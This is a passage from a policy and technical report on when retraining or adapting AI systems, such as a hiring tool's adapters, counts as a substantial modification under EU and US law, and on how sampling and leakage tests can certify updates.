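The Blue Guide applies a similar test to software, treating updates and repairs as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. This test is narrower than the AI Act's for changes that improve a system. A retrained adapter that made the hiring tool more accurate and less biased wouldn't increase the risk, so it probably wouldn't need a new assessment under the Blue Guide. Under the AI Act, someone could argue that an unplanned improvement still "affects" compliance, because Article 3(23) doesn't require the change to be for the worse. That reading would perversely discourage vendors from fixing biased adapters, and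 the Commission's guidelines could usefully rule it out.

The Blue Guide also reduces the work of reassessment, because the provider doesn't have to repeat tests or produce new documents for anything the modification didn't affect. If a new adapter affected only two of the ten days of work in a full assessment, reassessing all 1,200 variants would take 2,400 working days a year instead of 12,000, or about 11 full-time people instead of 55. That is still a lot for one hiring tool, so the vendor has good reason to include the adapters in its original plan.

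The guide is soft law, which authorities can use for guidance but don't have to follow. The EU's Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition binding from January 2027. That definition will matter for AI too, because the 2026 amendments moved AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act and into machinery law.

A closer parallel is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Its definition of a substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's, and the Commission has already drafted guidance on applying it to software updates. Under that draft, the test is whether an update introduces new or greater risks that the original risk assessment didn't anticipate. The factors include new ways for attackers to reach the product, new kinds of attack, and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. The draft also gives examples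 of updates that do and don't qualify as substantial modifications.

Schnurr recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds, because the thresholds concern only cybersecurity. The tests under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act can give different results for the same hiring tool, so a certifier can't use a finding under one law to decide the question under the other. Connecting the tool to recruiters' email could let an attacker send it hidden instructions, so that update might be substantial under the Cyber Resilience Act even if the tool's rankings stayed as accurate and fair as before. A biased adapter might be substantial under the AI Act even if it gave attackers no new way to attack the tool.

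### When an update to one system degrades another

Each of these tests compares a system with its own earlier version. Schnurr gives a hypothetical hospital example in which that isn't enough. The hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
- System B uses that estimate when it recommends anesthetic doses.
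- System C watches for patients who are getting worse after surgery. It uses a more sensitive alarm for patients whom System A rated as high-risk, and a less sensitive one for low-risk patients to avoid false alarms.
- System D uses System C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

System A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of change in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But System C may now perform worse, even though nobody has changed it.

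Suppose the old System A rated an 80-year-old as high-risk for surgery, and the new version correctly rates the same patient as low-risk. System C then switches to its less sensitive alarm. System C's vendor tested that alarm on people the old System A had rated as low-risk, who were mostly younger. If elderly patients show different warning signs, the alarm may sound too late, and System D could then recommend sending the patient home too early.

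An employer could have the same problem if it passed the hiring tool's scores to another company's program that invites everyone with at least 70 points to an interview. A new adapter might rank applicants in the same order but give everyone five points fewer. The vendor's tests of the ranking would show no change, but some applicants would no longer be invited to an interview.

To catch this, the vendor's plan should set limits on the scores themselves as well as on accuracy and bias, and the certificate should name any connected systems included in the tests. Someone also has to tell the other vendors about an update, but Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies notify one another of modifications. The hospital or employer is often the only party that knows which systems it has connected, so it should require notice of updates in its contracts and test the whole chain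 before accepting an update.

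## Working out who is responsible for an adapted general-purpose model

Three companies may shape an employer's variant of a hiring tool, though this report has so far treated only the vendor as having a provider's duties. A developer trains a general-purpose model, the vendor builds the hiring tool on it, and the employer supplies hiring records for further training or even runs that training itself. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for the provider of a high-risk system, such as the hiring tool, and the provider of the general-purpose model inside it. An employer can therefore become the provider of the system but not of the model.

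### How a customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes the 2026 amendments, lists three ways a customer or other company can take on the provider's duties:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
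- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Only the rule about names mentions contracts, so an employer that substantially modifies the hiring tool probably can't avoid the duties with a clause naming the vendor as provider. A contract could still decide who pays for the work.

A model's purpose can change without any technical change to the model. In an example from Schnurr, a company connects its own software to a general-purpose system, sends it a job description and a batch of CVs with a standard prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it hasn't modified the model.

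Lawyers disagree about more casual use. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that if a personnel department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, the company immediately becomes a provider, even if someone checks the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain about staff who only summarize and compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. He finds it equally unclear whether a university becomes a provider when its teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then grade the students' work themselves.

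I think the line between recruitment and clerical work should depend on whether the assistant's output sorts people. Asking for a ranking or a list of rejections is clearly recruitment, while asking for a two-paragraph summary of each CV is much closer to clerical work. But a summary can leave out the one qualification that mattered, so an employer that relies on summaries for hundreds of applicants shouldn't assume this use is safe.

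Responsibility is even harder to assign for agents. Suppose a manager asks an agent to "help fill this vacancy", and it scores the applicants without being told to. Article 25 of the EU AI Act applies to whoever modifies a system's intended purpose, but nobody deliberately chose a high-risk use. Schnurr concludes that the rule fits such systems poorly and that the Commission may need to issue guidance.

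### What the original provider still owes

Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". If one employer substantially modifies its copy of the hiring tool, the vendor presumably remains responsible for the other 399 copies.

The vendor also has to help the new provider comply. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. Without this help, an employer could be required to carry out a conformity assessment of a model it had no means of examining.

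This rule exempts an original provider that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The hiring vendor can't use this exemption because its tool is already high-risk, but the developer of a general assistant can. If the developer did, an employer that turned the assistant into a recruiting tool would have the provider's duties but no right under this rule to the developer's documents. A certifier should therefore read the assistant's terms of use before planning any tests.

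Article 25 separately requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the suppliers will give. This requirement applies to the hiring vendor and the model developer. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

### When the vendor supplies the tools and the customer supplies the data

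Article 25 applies to whoever makes a substantial modification, but doesn't specify who that is when two companies contribute. In a typical tuning service, the employer uploads its records and picks a few settings. The vendor's servers then train and store the adapter, and the employer never holds the weights.

In a footnote, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that when a model is fine-tuned through its developer's online service, control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. The footnote concerns models rather than high-risk systems, but the same reasoning would make the vendor responsible for adapters trained on its servers.

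On the other hand, the employer chose the data, which largely determines what an adapter learns. Hacker and Holweg would attribute a discriminatory result to the company that fine-tuned the model if the original model didn't produce that result. That principle doesn't settle who is responsible when one company chose the data and the other ran the training.

For a high-risk system, the original assessment is a useful starting point. If the vendor planned for customers to train adapters and the result stays within that plan, the adaptation is probably not a substantial modification, so the provider stays the same. The table shows how I would apply this to the hiring tool.

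| What happens | Likely provider of the employer's variant |
|---|---|
| The vendor trains an adapter on the employer's records | The vendor |
| The employer uses the vendor's tuning service, and the adapter passes the planned tests | The vendor |
| The tuning service releases an adapter without testing it, and the adapter is biased | Unclear, but the vendor controlled the weights and could have blocked the release |
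| The employer gets around the vendor's limits to train the tool for jobs that the assessment excluded | The employer |
| The employer downloads the weights and retrains them in a way the vendor didn't plan for | The employer, if the change is substantial |

A vendor that offers tuning with few limits, hoping to shift the duties to employers, would be taking a risk, because a regulator could reasonably ask why the company that built the service and held the weights didn't test the tuned models. An employer should ask the vendor for its test results on the employer's adapter and for a written statement of which changes would make the employer the provider.

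### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is more than 10<sup>25</sup>.

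The Act doesn't specify who has these duties after another company modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

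For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, C, is about 6PD operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens used in training. If an employer fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens, it uses about 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>7</sup> = 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. If the original training took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the one-third threshold is about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, nearly three million times what the employer used.

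Training all 1,200 of the hiring vendor's adapters for a year would take only 7.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a two-thousandth of the threshold. Since the number of weights is the same in both calculations, a modifier would in effect have to train on a third as much text as the developer did to reach the threshold, or about 28 trillion tokens in this case.

Customers often don't know how much compute the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold:

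- For a model with systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10<sup>25</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10<sup>23</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The Commission uses 10<sup>23</sup> as its indicator that a model is general-purpose at all.

In the example, the substitute is five times stricter than the real threshold, but the employer is still more than 500,000 times below it.

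A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the European Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

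### Why the developer's own updates count as one model

The Commission treats later training by the original developer differently. A model's lifecycle begins with the large initial training run and includes anything the developer does to the model afterward, however much compute that takes. The developer must keep the documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks throughout the lifecycle.

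If the developer of a tuning service counts as the one modifying the model because it controls the weights, hundreds of customers' variants could all belong to one model's lifecycle. The developer couldn't disclaim responsibility for them, but it also wouldn't need separate documents for each. A certifier shouldn't use this definition of "the same model", because two versions from one lifecycle can behave very differently.

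*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could train a model to just below a legal compute threshold, then do the rest of the training and call it fine-tuning. The lifecycle rule in the guidelines addresses this loophole by requiring the developer to add together the compute used in both stages.

The loophole may remain if two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and another adds 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The total is above 10<sup>25</sup>, but the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so the indicator doesn't make it a provider. According to Hacker and Holweg, the Commission's earlier draft would have covered a modification that first pushed the combined total over 10<sup>25</sup>. The final guidelines' rules for modifiers don't include that test. *The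 Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* also identifies fine-tuning by successive companies as a possible way around the rules.

### Whether compute is a good proxy for changed behavior

The 20 biased adapters in the earlier example could use the same compute as the 380 fair ones, so a compute threshold can't separate them. Hacker and Holweg make a similar criticism, citing "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behavior significantly and unexpectedly, and attacks in which a little poisoned data does a lot of damage. System prompts and retrieved documents can change behavior with no training compute at all.

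The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It defends the threshold mainly on practical grounds, arguing that companies can estimate compute fairly easily and that a relative threshold treats small and large models alike. A modification above the threshold will usually involve a lot of new data, which makes the duties on copyright and training content relevant. The Commission also argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect systemic risk. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

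These reasons are good enough for using the threshold to decide who should document a general-purpose model. The threshold isn't used to decide whether a hiring tool is fair, for which they would be poor reasons. An employer whose adaptation falls three million times below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

The criticism is most convincing for uses that aren't high-risk. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organization that uses little compute to fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech, producing a chatbot that isn't a high-risk system. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, so if the one-third compute threshold determines who is responsible, nobody has to evaluate the new chatbot's risks under the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

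The Commission's guidelines can fairly be read as treating the compute threshold as only an indicator and a significant change in systemic risk as the real test. But the Commission's FAQ describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company deciding whether it has duties will probably follow the FAQ.

### Adding a risk check to the compute threshold

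Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at who a modification could harm and how. A modifier would become a provider if the modification crossed the threshold or the scan revealed a major risk.

They apply this to several kinds of adaptation. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive usually wouldn't make the company a provider, but connecting it to documents from a nuclear oversight agency might. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data usually wouldn't count as substantial, but fine-tuning on data known to be heavily biased would, even if the dataset were small. They would also generally count reinforcement learning from people's ratings as substantial, because it changes how a model balances competing goals.

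If fine-tuning can change a model unexpectedly, as Hacker and Holweg's own evidence suggests, a company whose scan consists only of thinking through the likely consequences may miss the change. The company also benefits from finding nothing. Even an honest employer might believe that its biased hiring records reflect good judgment, and would discover the problem only by testing the adapter.

Hacker and Holweg propose an intermediate category to make the consequences less severe. Companies that substantially modify a model would have to evaluate the risks in advance, in proportion to the change, without taking on every duty of a model provider. Companies that make minor modifications would scan for consequences and keep records. This would require new rules from the Commission or legislators.

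### Sharing the tests between the companies

"Federated compliance", a proposal for shared compliance, is more useful to a certifier than proposals that require a change in the law, because companies can adopt it without waiting for one. The original developer tests the base model on general benchmarks, and the customer tests the adapted model in its actual use. Someone then runs the same tests on both versions and compares the results.

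For the hiring tool, a tester could run the same 2,000 applications through three versions. Suppose the impact ratio for women is 0.95 with the general model and a simple ranking prompt, 0.93 with the vendor's tool before adaptation, and 0.72 with one employer's adapter. In that case, training the adapter introduced most of the disparity. If the ratios were instead 0.75, 0.74 and 0.72, most of the disparity would come from the general model, and retraining one employer's adapter wouldn't fix the problem for other employers.

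The comparison shows when a fault appeared, but not always who could best have prevented it. Since even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, blaming the customer alone would be unfair if the developer knew how fragile those safeguards were. The developer should therefore also test how the model responds to typical fine-tuning and pass the results on. Hacker and Holweg do allow for joint responsibility when both companies contribute to a harm. (A modifier's liability to injured people is a separate matter from its duties under the AI Act.)

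Comparative testing also requires a copy of the original model, which may be gone if the developer has retired it. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference versions. These files take up gigabytes to terabytes, so storing them is feasible. If a developer hadn't deposited a model, a new law could presume the developer at fault for a harmful output until the developer showed that the unmodified model didn't produce it. Developers could do this through a neutral third party to protect trade secrets.

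Hacker and Holweg would let small companies rely on consequence scanning, codes of conduct and standard templates. That would save money, but a small employer's adapter can be just as biased as a large employer's. Having the vendor compare both versions of the model for every employer would be safer, since the vendor already has the versions and the tests.

### Modified models in US state laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer adds later. According to the National Law Review, the reporting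 duty is already in effect.

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but don't have to publish such a framework. In both cases the developer largely sets its own threshold, so two companies could make the same change and disagree about whether to report it.

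An employer that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is very unlikely to be a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition depends on how much computing power the employer itself has used or intends to use. The threshold is about 17 million times what the employer in the earlier example would use. New York's RAISE Act, which also targets developers of the largest models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

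Colorado regulates particular uses of AI, including hiring. It replaced its 2024 AI Act before that law took effect (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026). The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

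Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines two kinds of change. An "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted use. A "material update" is a new version that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use, or to change the developer's stated intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes don't count unless they have such an effect. The developer must notify its customers of both kinds within a reasonable time.

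A company that deliberately turns another system into a hiring tool can become a "developer" under the Colorado law, unless it uses the tool only internally and doesn't make it available to anyone else for hiring decisions. An employer that turned a general assistant into its own applicant-ranking tool would become a provider in the EU but not a developer in Colorado. It would still have a deployer's duties, such as telling applicants about the tool and, where commercially reasonable, offering rejected applicants a human review.

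Unlike the EU AI Act, Colorado's definitions contain no exception for systems that keep learning. If a tool learns from each hiring decision, the learning probably isn't an intentional and substantial modification as long as the tool's use stays the same. It could be a material update, though, since that definition includes changes to model parameters. The missing exception matters less than it would in the EU, because a material update requires the developer to notify customers, not to carry out a new conformity assessment. A vendor could comply by telling an employer that its adapter had changed, without testing whether the new adapter was biased.

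## Testing many variants from a sample and checking that changes stay in scope

Fully assessing all 1,200 of the hiring vendor's yearly variants would take 12,000 working days. An assessor can instead assess a random sample and calculate how many bad variants the rest could contain. Updates need a different test, which checks that retraining changed only the decisions the vendor meant to change.

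### How many variants to assess

Suppose a share p of all variants would fail the assessment. If the population is very large, the chance that n randomly chosen variants all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. When p is 5%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 59. So if an assessor tests 59 variants and none fails, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the population would fail. Quality Digest gives the general formula, in which C is the confidence and R is the share that has to pass:

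n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In a small population the assessor can test slightly fewer variants, because each one tested leaves fewer untested. Darby (2010), in *Sample Sizes for Confidence Limits for Reliability*, calculated the correct sample sizes for Sandia National Laboratories, which has to judge the reliability of US nuclear weapons from a sample. An older Sandia method had produced samples that were too small. For a stockpile of 100, it gave a sample of 32 weapons when 90% confidence required 37. The table applies the correct method at 95% confidence, assuming that no variant in the sample fails.

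| Claim | Sample from a very large population | Sample from 400 variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% would fail | 29 | 28 |
| Fewer than 5% would fail | 59 | 55 |
| Fewer than 1% would fail | 299 | 211 |
| Fewer than 1 in 400 would fail | 1,197 | 380 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 would fail | 29,956 | 380 |

The 20 biased adapters in the earlier example are 5% of 400. A random sample of 55 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 40% for a sample of ten. With three releases a year, assessing 55 variants per release would take 1,650 working days a year.

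The calculation holds even if variants aren't independent, which matters because adapters trained on one base model can share faults. But the sample must be random, so the assessor should draw it from a complete list of variants, and the vendor shouldn't find out which ones were chosen early enough to fix them before testing.

Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare faults. To exclude a failure share of 1 in 10,000, an assessor must test about 30,000 variants and find no failures, which is conceivable only for a product with a huge number of variants, such as a consumer assistant with memory. Among 400 employers, one bad variant is already a share of 1 in 400, so for both of the last two rows of the table, the assessor must rule out even one bad variant by testing 380 of the 400.

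Darby also points out that the remaining risk is all in the untested items. After 55 variants pass, 19 of the other 345 could still be bad. An employer whose variant wasn't tested has learned something about the vendor but has no direct evidence about its own variant.

### How many test inputs each variant needs

These sample sizes assume the assessor can tell good variants from bad ones without error. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), an industrial standard for samples with no failures, can account for such errors, but only when the tester knows roughly how common they are.

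Suppose a variant passes if its impact ratio is at least 0.8 on a random set of test applications, half of them from women. A variant that selects 40% of men and 30% of women has a true ratio of 0.75 and should fail, but it would pass by luck about 15% of the time with 2,000 applications and about 38% of the time with 200. To make up for such mistakes in a large population of variants, the assessor would have to test 69 variants instead of 59 when using 2,000 applications, and about 95 when using 200. Adding test applications will usually be cheaper than testing more variants.

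Good variants can also fail by accident. If each has a 1% chance of failing, a sample of 55 good variants has a 42% chance of at least one failure. The vendor will be tempted to explain the failure away and ask for a new sample, which would make the 95% confidence level meaningless. The assessor can avoid this by deciding beforehand to tolerate one failure. Darby's method also covers this case, but the sample for 400 employers rises from 55 to 85.

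### Heavily adapted variants, and how long a result lasts

A simple random sample gives every variant the same chance of selection, even if some are much riskier. If 40 of the 400 employers have fully fine-tuned models and the other 360 have small adapters, a sample of 55 would contain five or six of the fine-tuned models on average. If it contained five and they all passed, as many as 17 of the 40 could still be bad.

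To claim that fewer than 5% of each group would fail, the assessor would have to test 31 of the 40 fine-tuned models and 54 of the 360 adapters. Since 31 is already most of the fine-tuned models, it would make sense to test all 40. The assessor should then report the groups separately, because pooling the results would give the fine-tuned models far more weight than their share of the population.

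The result covers the variants that existed when the assessor drew the sample. If 30 new employers sign up the following week, up to 49 of the 430 variants (11%) could be bad. When the vendor retrains all the adapters four months later, it creates a new population that nobody has sampled.

### Declaring an update's scope before training it

Medical change plans and the EU's exception for planned changes both presuppose that someone can show an update stayed within its plan. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to do this for language models. If the hiring vendor wanted to improve its rankings for nursing jobs, it would work like this:

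1. Before training, the vendor writes down the declared scope, which is the set of inputs on which it expects decisions to change. Here that is applications for nursing jobs. The scope can be a rule, a description that a fixed AI judge applies, or a score with a cut-off.
2. The vendor publishes a hash of this declaration, so that it can't quietly redraw the scope later.
3. It trains the update.
4. It runs the old and new models on the same incoming applications, while only the old model's decisions count.
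5. It counts how often the two models disagree about applications outside the scope, and stops when it has enough evidence that the rate is below a chosen limit.

The test compares two models with each other, so nobody has to know the right decision for any application. This matters for hiring, where the right decision is often impossible to know.

The check measures scope mass, the share of all inputs that fall inside the declared scope, and leakage, the share of decisions outside that scope that the update changes. A vendor that declared every input to be in scope would have no leakage, so low leakage means little unless scope mass is also low.

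It might seem simpler to limit the total share of decisions that change:

total change = (scope mass × share changed inside) + ((1 − scope mass) × leakage)

A limit on the share of all decisions that may change doesn't work for an update that is supposed to change some of them. In one experiment, Usama and Qadir taught a model a company rule for filing news articles. The update's scope was 8.9% of the traffic, and it changed 23.7% of the decisions there. That is 0.089 × 0.237 = 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would break a 2% limit even if it changed nothing outside the scope. A 5% limit would allow this update, but it would also allow one that changed nothing inside the scope and 5.5% of the decisions outside it.

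### Checking the results as they arrive

If the vendor decides in advance to check 59 applications outside the scope, and the two models agree on all of them, the vendor can say with 95% confidence that leakage is below 5%, by the same arithmetic as for 59 variants. But a company with a stream of applications will look at the results repeatedly and stop when it likes them. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence limit after every five inputs, and this procedure wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% threshold.

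Their tests stay valid no matter how often the tester checks the results. One test works like a series of bets against the claim that leakage is 5% or more, starting with a stake of 1. Each time the models agree, money placed on zero leakage grows by a factor of 1/0.95. If leakage really is 5% or more, the bets are fair at best, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

A tester who bet the whole stake on zero leakage would reach 20 after 59 inputs without a leak, but a single leak would lose it all. Usama and Qadir bet only half on zero leakage and spread the rest over small positive rates, so some of the stake can remain after a few leaks. If there are no leaks, the half bet on zero leakage reaches 20 on its own by the 72nd input.

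Their main test needs about 158 inputs in the same situation. It keeps a running upper limit on leakage instead of testing one limit chosen beforehand, so a vendor that fails to certify a limit of 2% can still claim 5% from the same data. Both tests need many more inputs for updates that leak a little.

### How much ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir tried this on 256 updated models, starting from six models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Most of the test traffic was a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields, and a model's decision was the answer letter it ranked highest. The table shows narrow updates, trained with adapters, to two of the models. The last column gives the leakage after the training remedy described below.

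| Model and update | Scope mass | Changed decisions that were in scope | Leakage | Leakage with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 18.4% | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal | 11.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, news rule | 8.9% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 18.4% | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 11.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
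| Llama 3.1 8B, news rule | 8.9% | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Across the medical, legal and news-rule updates trained this way, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions were in scope. None of these updates could get a certificate for 5% leakage without the remedy.

Most of this did not show up in accuracy figures. Qwen's medical update switched 7.7% of decisions outside its scope between right and wrong. Most of these switches canceled out, so accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points. Similarly, ten fine-tuned models published by other developers changed 6% to 14% of decisions, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points.

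The news rule, which was to file science and technology stories under business, leaked most. This was because business was always answer C and science was always answer D in the training data, so the models began choosing C on unrelated questions. Shuffling the order of the answers cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. A hiring adapter could similarly learn an accidental feature of one employer's application form.

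An AI judge that read a description of each update did little better than chance at predicting which other decisions the update would change. For the medical and legal updates, the best predictor was how close the old model had been to a tie. These updates changed more than half of the near-ties outside their scope, but well under 1% of the most confident decisions. The hiring vendor should therefore expect most accidental changes among applicants near the shortlist cut-off, where a small change matters most.

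A short trial run of the training predicted the changes much better than the description did. The vendor could use that prediction to declare a more realistic scope, but to keep leakage to 5%, the scope would have to cover 19% to 40% of all traffic.

### Training that preserves the old decisions

The remedy, called anchoring, adds a second goal to training. The model learns its new task while also seeing unlabeled questions from ordinary traffic, and the training penalizes it for moving away from the old model's answers to them:

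training loss = loss on the new task + β × distance from the old model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The number β sets how strongly the old answers constrain the model. Usama and Qadir chose this distance because it limits leakage directly. If the probabilities of the old model's top two choices differed by g, an update can change the decision only if the divergence on that question is at least g²/2. A gap of 0.4, for example, requires a divergence of at least 0.08. Across all 256 models, average divergence outside the scope and leakage rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

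With anchoring, all six updates in the table were certified for 5% leakage after 200 to 1,750 unlabeled inputs. Llama's medical update needed the stronger setting, β = 10. After retraining with new random seeds, all six also passed on held-out traffic. The main drawback was that Qwen's small medical improvement fell from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

More familiar precautions (training for less time, shrinking the adapter's effect and mixing in old examples) did worse than anchoring, because they all left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Anchoring worked only when the anchor questions had the same format as the real traffic, and full fine-tuning qualified only with very small training steps. Even with anchoring, updates to a third model, Mistral 7B, leaked too much to certify reliably.

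Anchoring preserves bad decisions along with good ones. If the vendor's old adapter ranked women too low for warehouse jobs, an anchored update for nursing jobs would tend to keep those rankings, and correcting them would count as leakage under the certificate.

An update can also meet an overall leakage limit while changing most decisions about a small group. In one experiment, an anchored update that inserted false facts into Qwen had only 5.3% leakage overall but changed 89% of the decisions about closely related facts. If applicants over 60 made up 3% of a hiring tool's out-of-scope traffic, an update could change every decision about them and still have only 3% leakage. The assessor should name such groups beforehand and test each separately.

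### Why no update could be certified on open-ended chat

A model can give different answers to the same question because computers process requests in batches, and a different batch size changes the rounding in the calculations. On the multiple-choice questions, batch size alone changed 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and 0.9% of Llama's. Leakage below about 1% therefore can't be certified unless the vendor makes the calculations exactly repeatable.

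The problem is far worse for long answers, because one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 ordinary chat prompts and had another model judge whether the substance of each response had changed. Changing only the batch size altered the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's responses and 11.4% of Llama's. Ordinary updates altered 40% to 51% of responses, and anchored updates altered 23% to 40%. In some cases, anchored updates altered no more responses than a tiny random change to the weights did.

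No update could be certified at a limit of 5% or even 10%, since the unchanged model would have failed too. The judge's mistakes may have added to the count, but nobody checked its verdicts against human judgments.

Short written answers were easier to certify. When the models wrote out their answers to the multiple-choice questions, the main test certified five of the six anchored updates at 5%, and the betting test certified all six. A hiring vendor could therefore certify decisions such as "shortlist" or "reject", but not the assistant's conversations with recruiters about those decisions. The vendor could try reducing each conversation to a few decisions, such as whether the assistant recommended an interview.

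### Certifying that accuracy has not fallen

Leakage measures where an update acted, but not whether it improved the model. Other methods certify that a new model is not meaningfully less accurate than the old one. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) relies on the fact that an update can't affect accuracy on inputs where both models give the same answer. If they disagree on 0.4% of inputs, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.4 percentage points, so a limit of 1 point can be certified without looking up any correct answers.

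When the models disagree more often, the tester finds the correct answers for a random sample of the disagreements. At a 1% limit, the tester needed no correct answers for 56% of the harmless updates in Balachandran's main trials. Updates with too much disagreement for this needed a median of 327 correct answers, compared with 2,906 when the tester checked ordinary traffic instead. These trials used classifiers, and a smaller set of trials with language models of up to 1.4 billion weights gave similar results. The guarantees don't cover open-ended chat.

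The tester has to decide which disagreements to check before seeing how they turned out. If the hiring vendor checked only the cases where a rejected applicant complained, the calculation would no longer be valid.

An average can still hide harm to one group, so Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, test each group separately and keep the old model unless the new one passes for all of them. They show that the common rule of releasing an update unless a test detects harm can fail badly. In a simulation with 32 groups and 512 examples in each, the update harmed one group slightly more than the limit allowed. The common rule released it 99.7% of the time, while a rule requiring evidence that no group was harmed beyond the limit released it 2.6% of the time.

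The common rule favors vendors with little data, including those with many small employers, because they would be less likely to detect harm. The stricter rule can reject good updates when data is scarce. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on models that read handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit, it rejected every update, including a set that raised average accuracy.

| Claim about the update | Are correct answers necessary? | Problem it could miss |
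|---|---|---|
| It changed few decisions outside its scope (Usama and Qadir) | No | The changes inside the scope are bad |
| Average accuracy fell by less than a set limit (Balachandran) | Only for some disagreements, and sometimes for none | Gains for one group hide losses for another |
| No listed group lost more than a set limit (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes, if the score is accuracy | A group that nobody listed is worse off |

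A vendor that tries many candidates needs to limit the total chance of wrongly passing any of them, as does a manufacturer that submits many medical updates. Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates and found that at least one passed in 97.5% of trials when each was allowed a 5% chance of error, but in 3.0% when the 5% was divided among them. The vendor can also choose its best candidate on separate data and test only that one.

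### How allowances add up over successive updates

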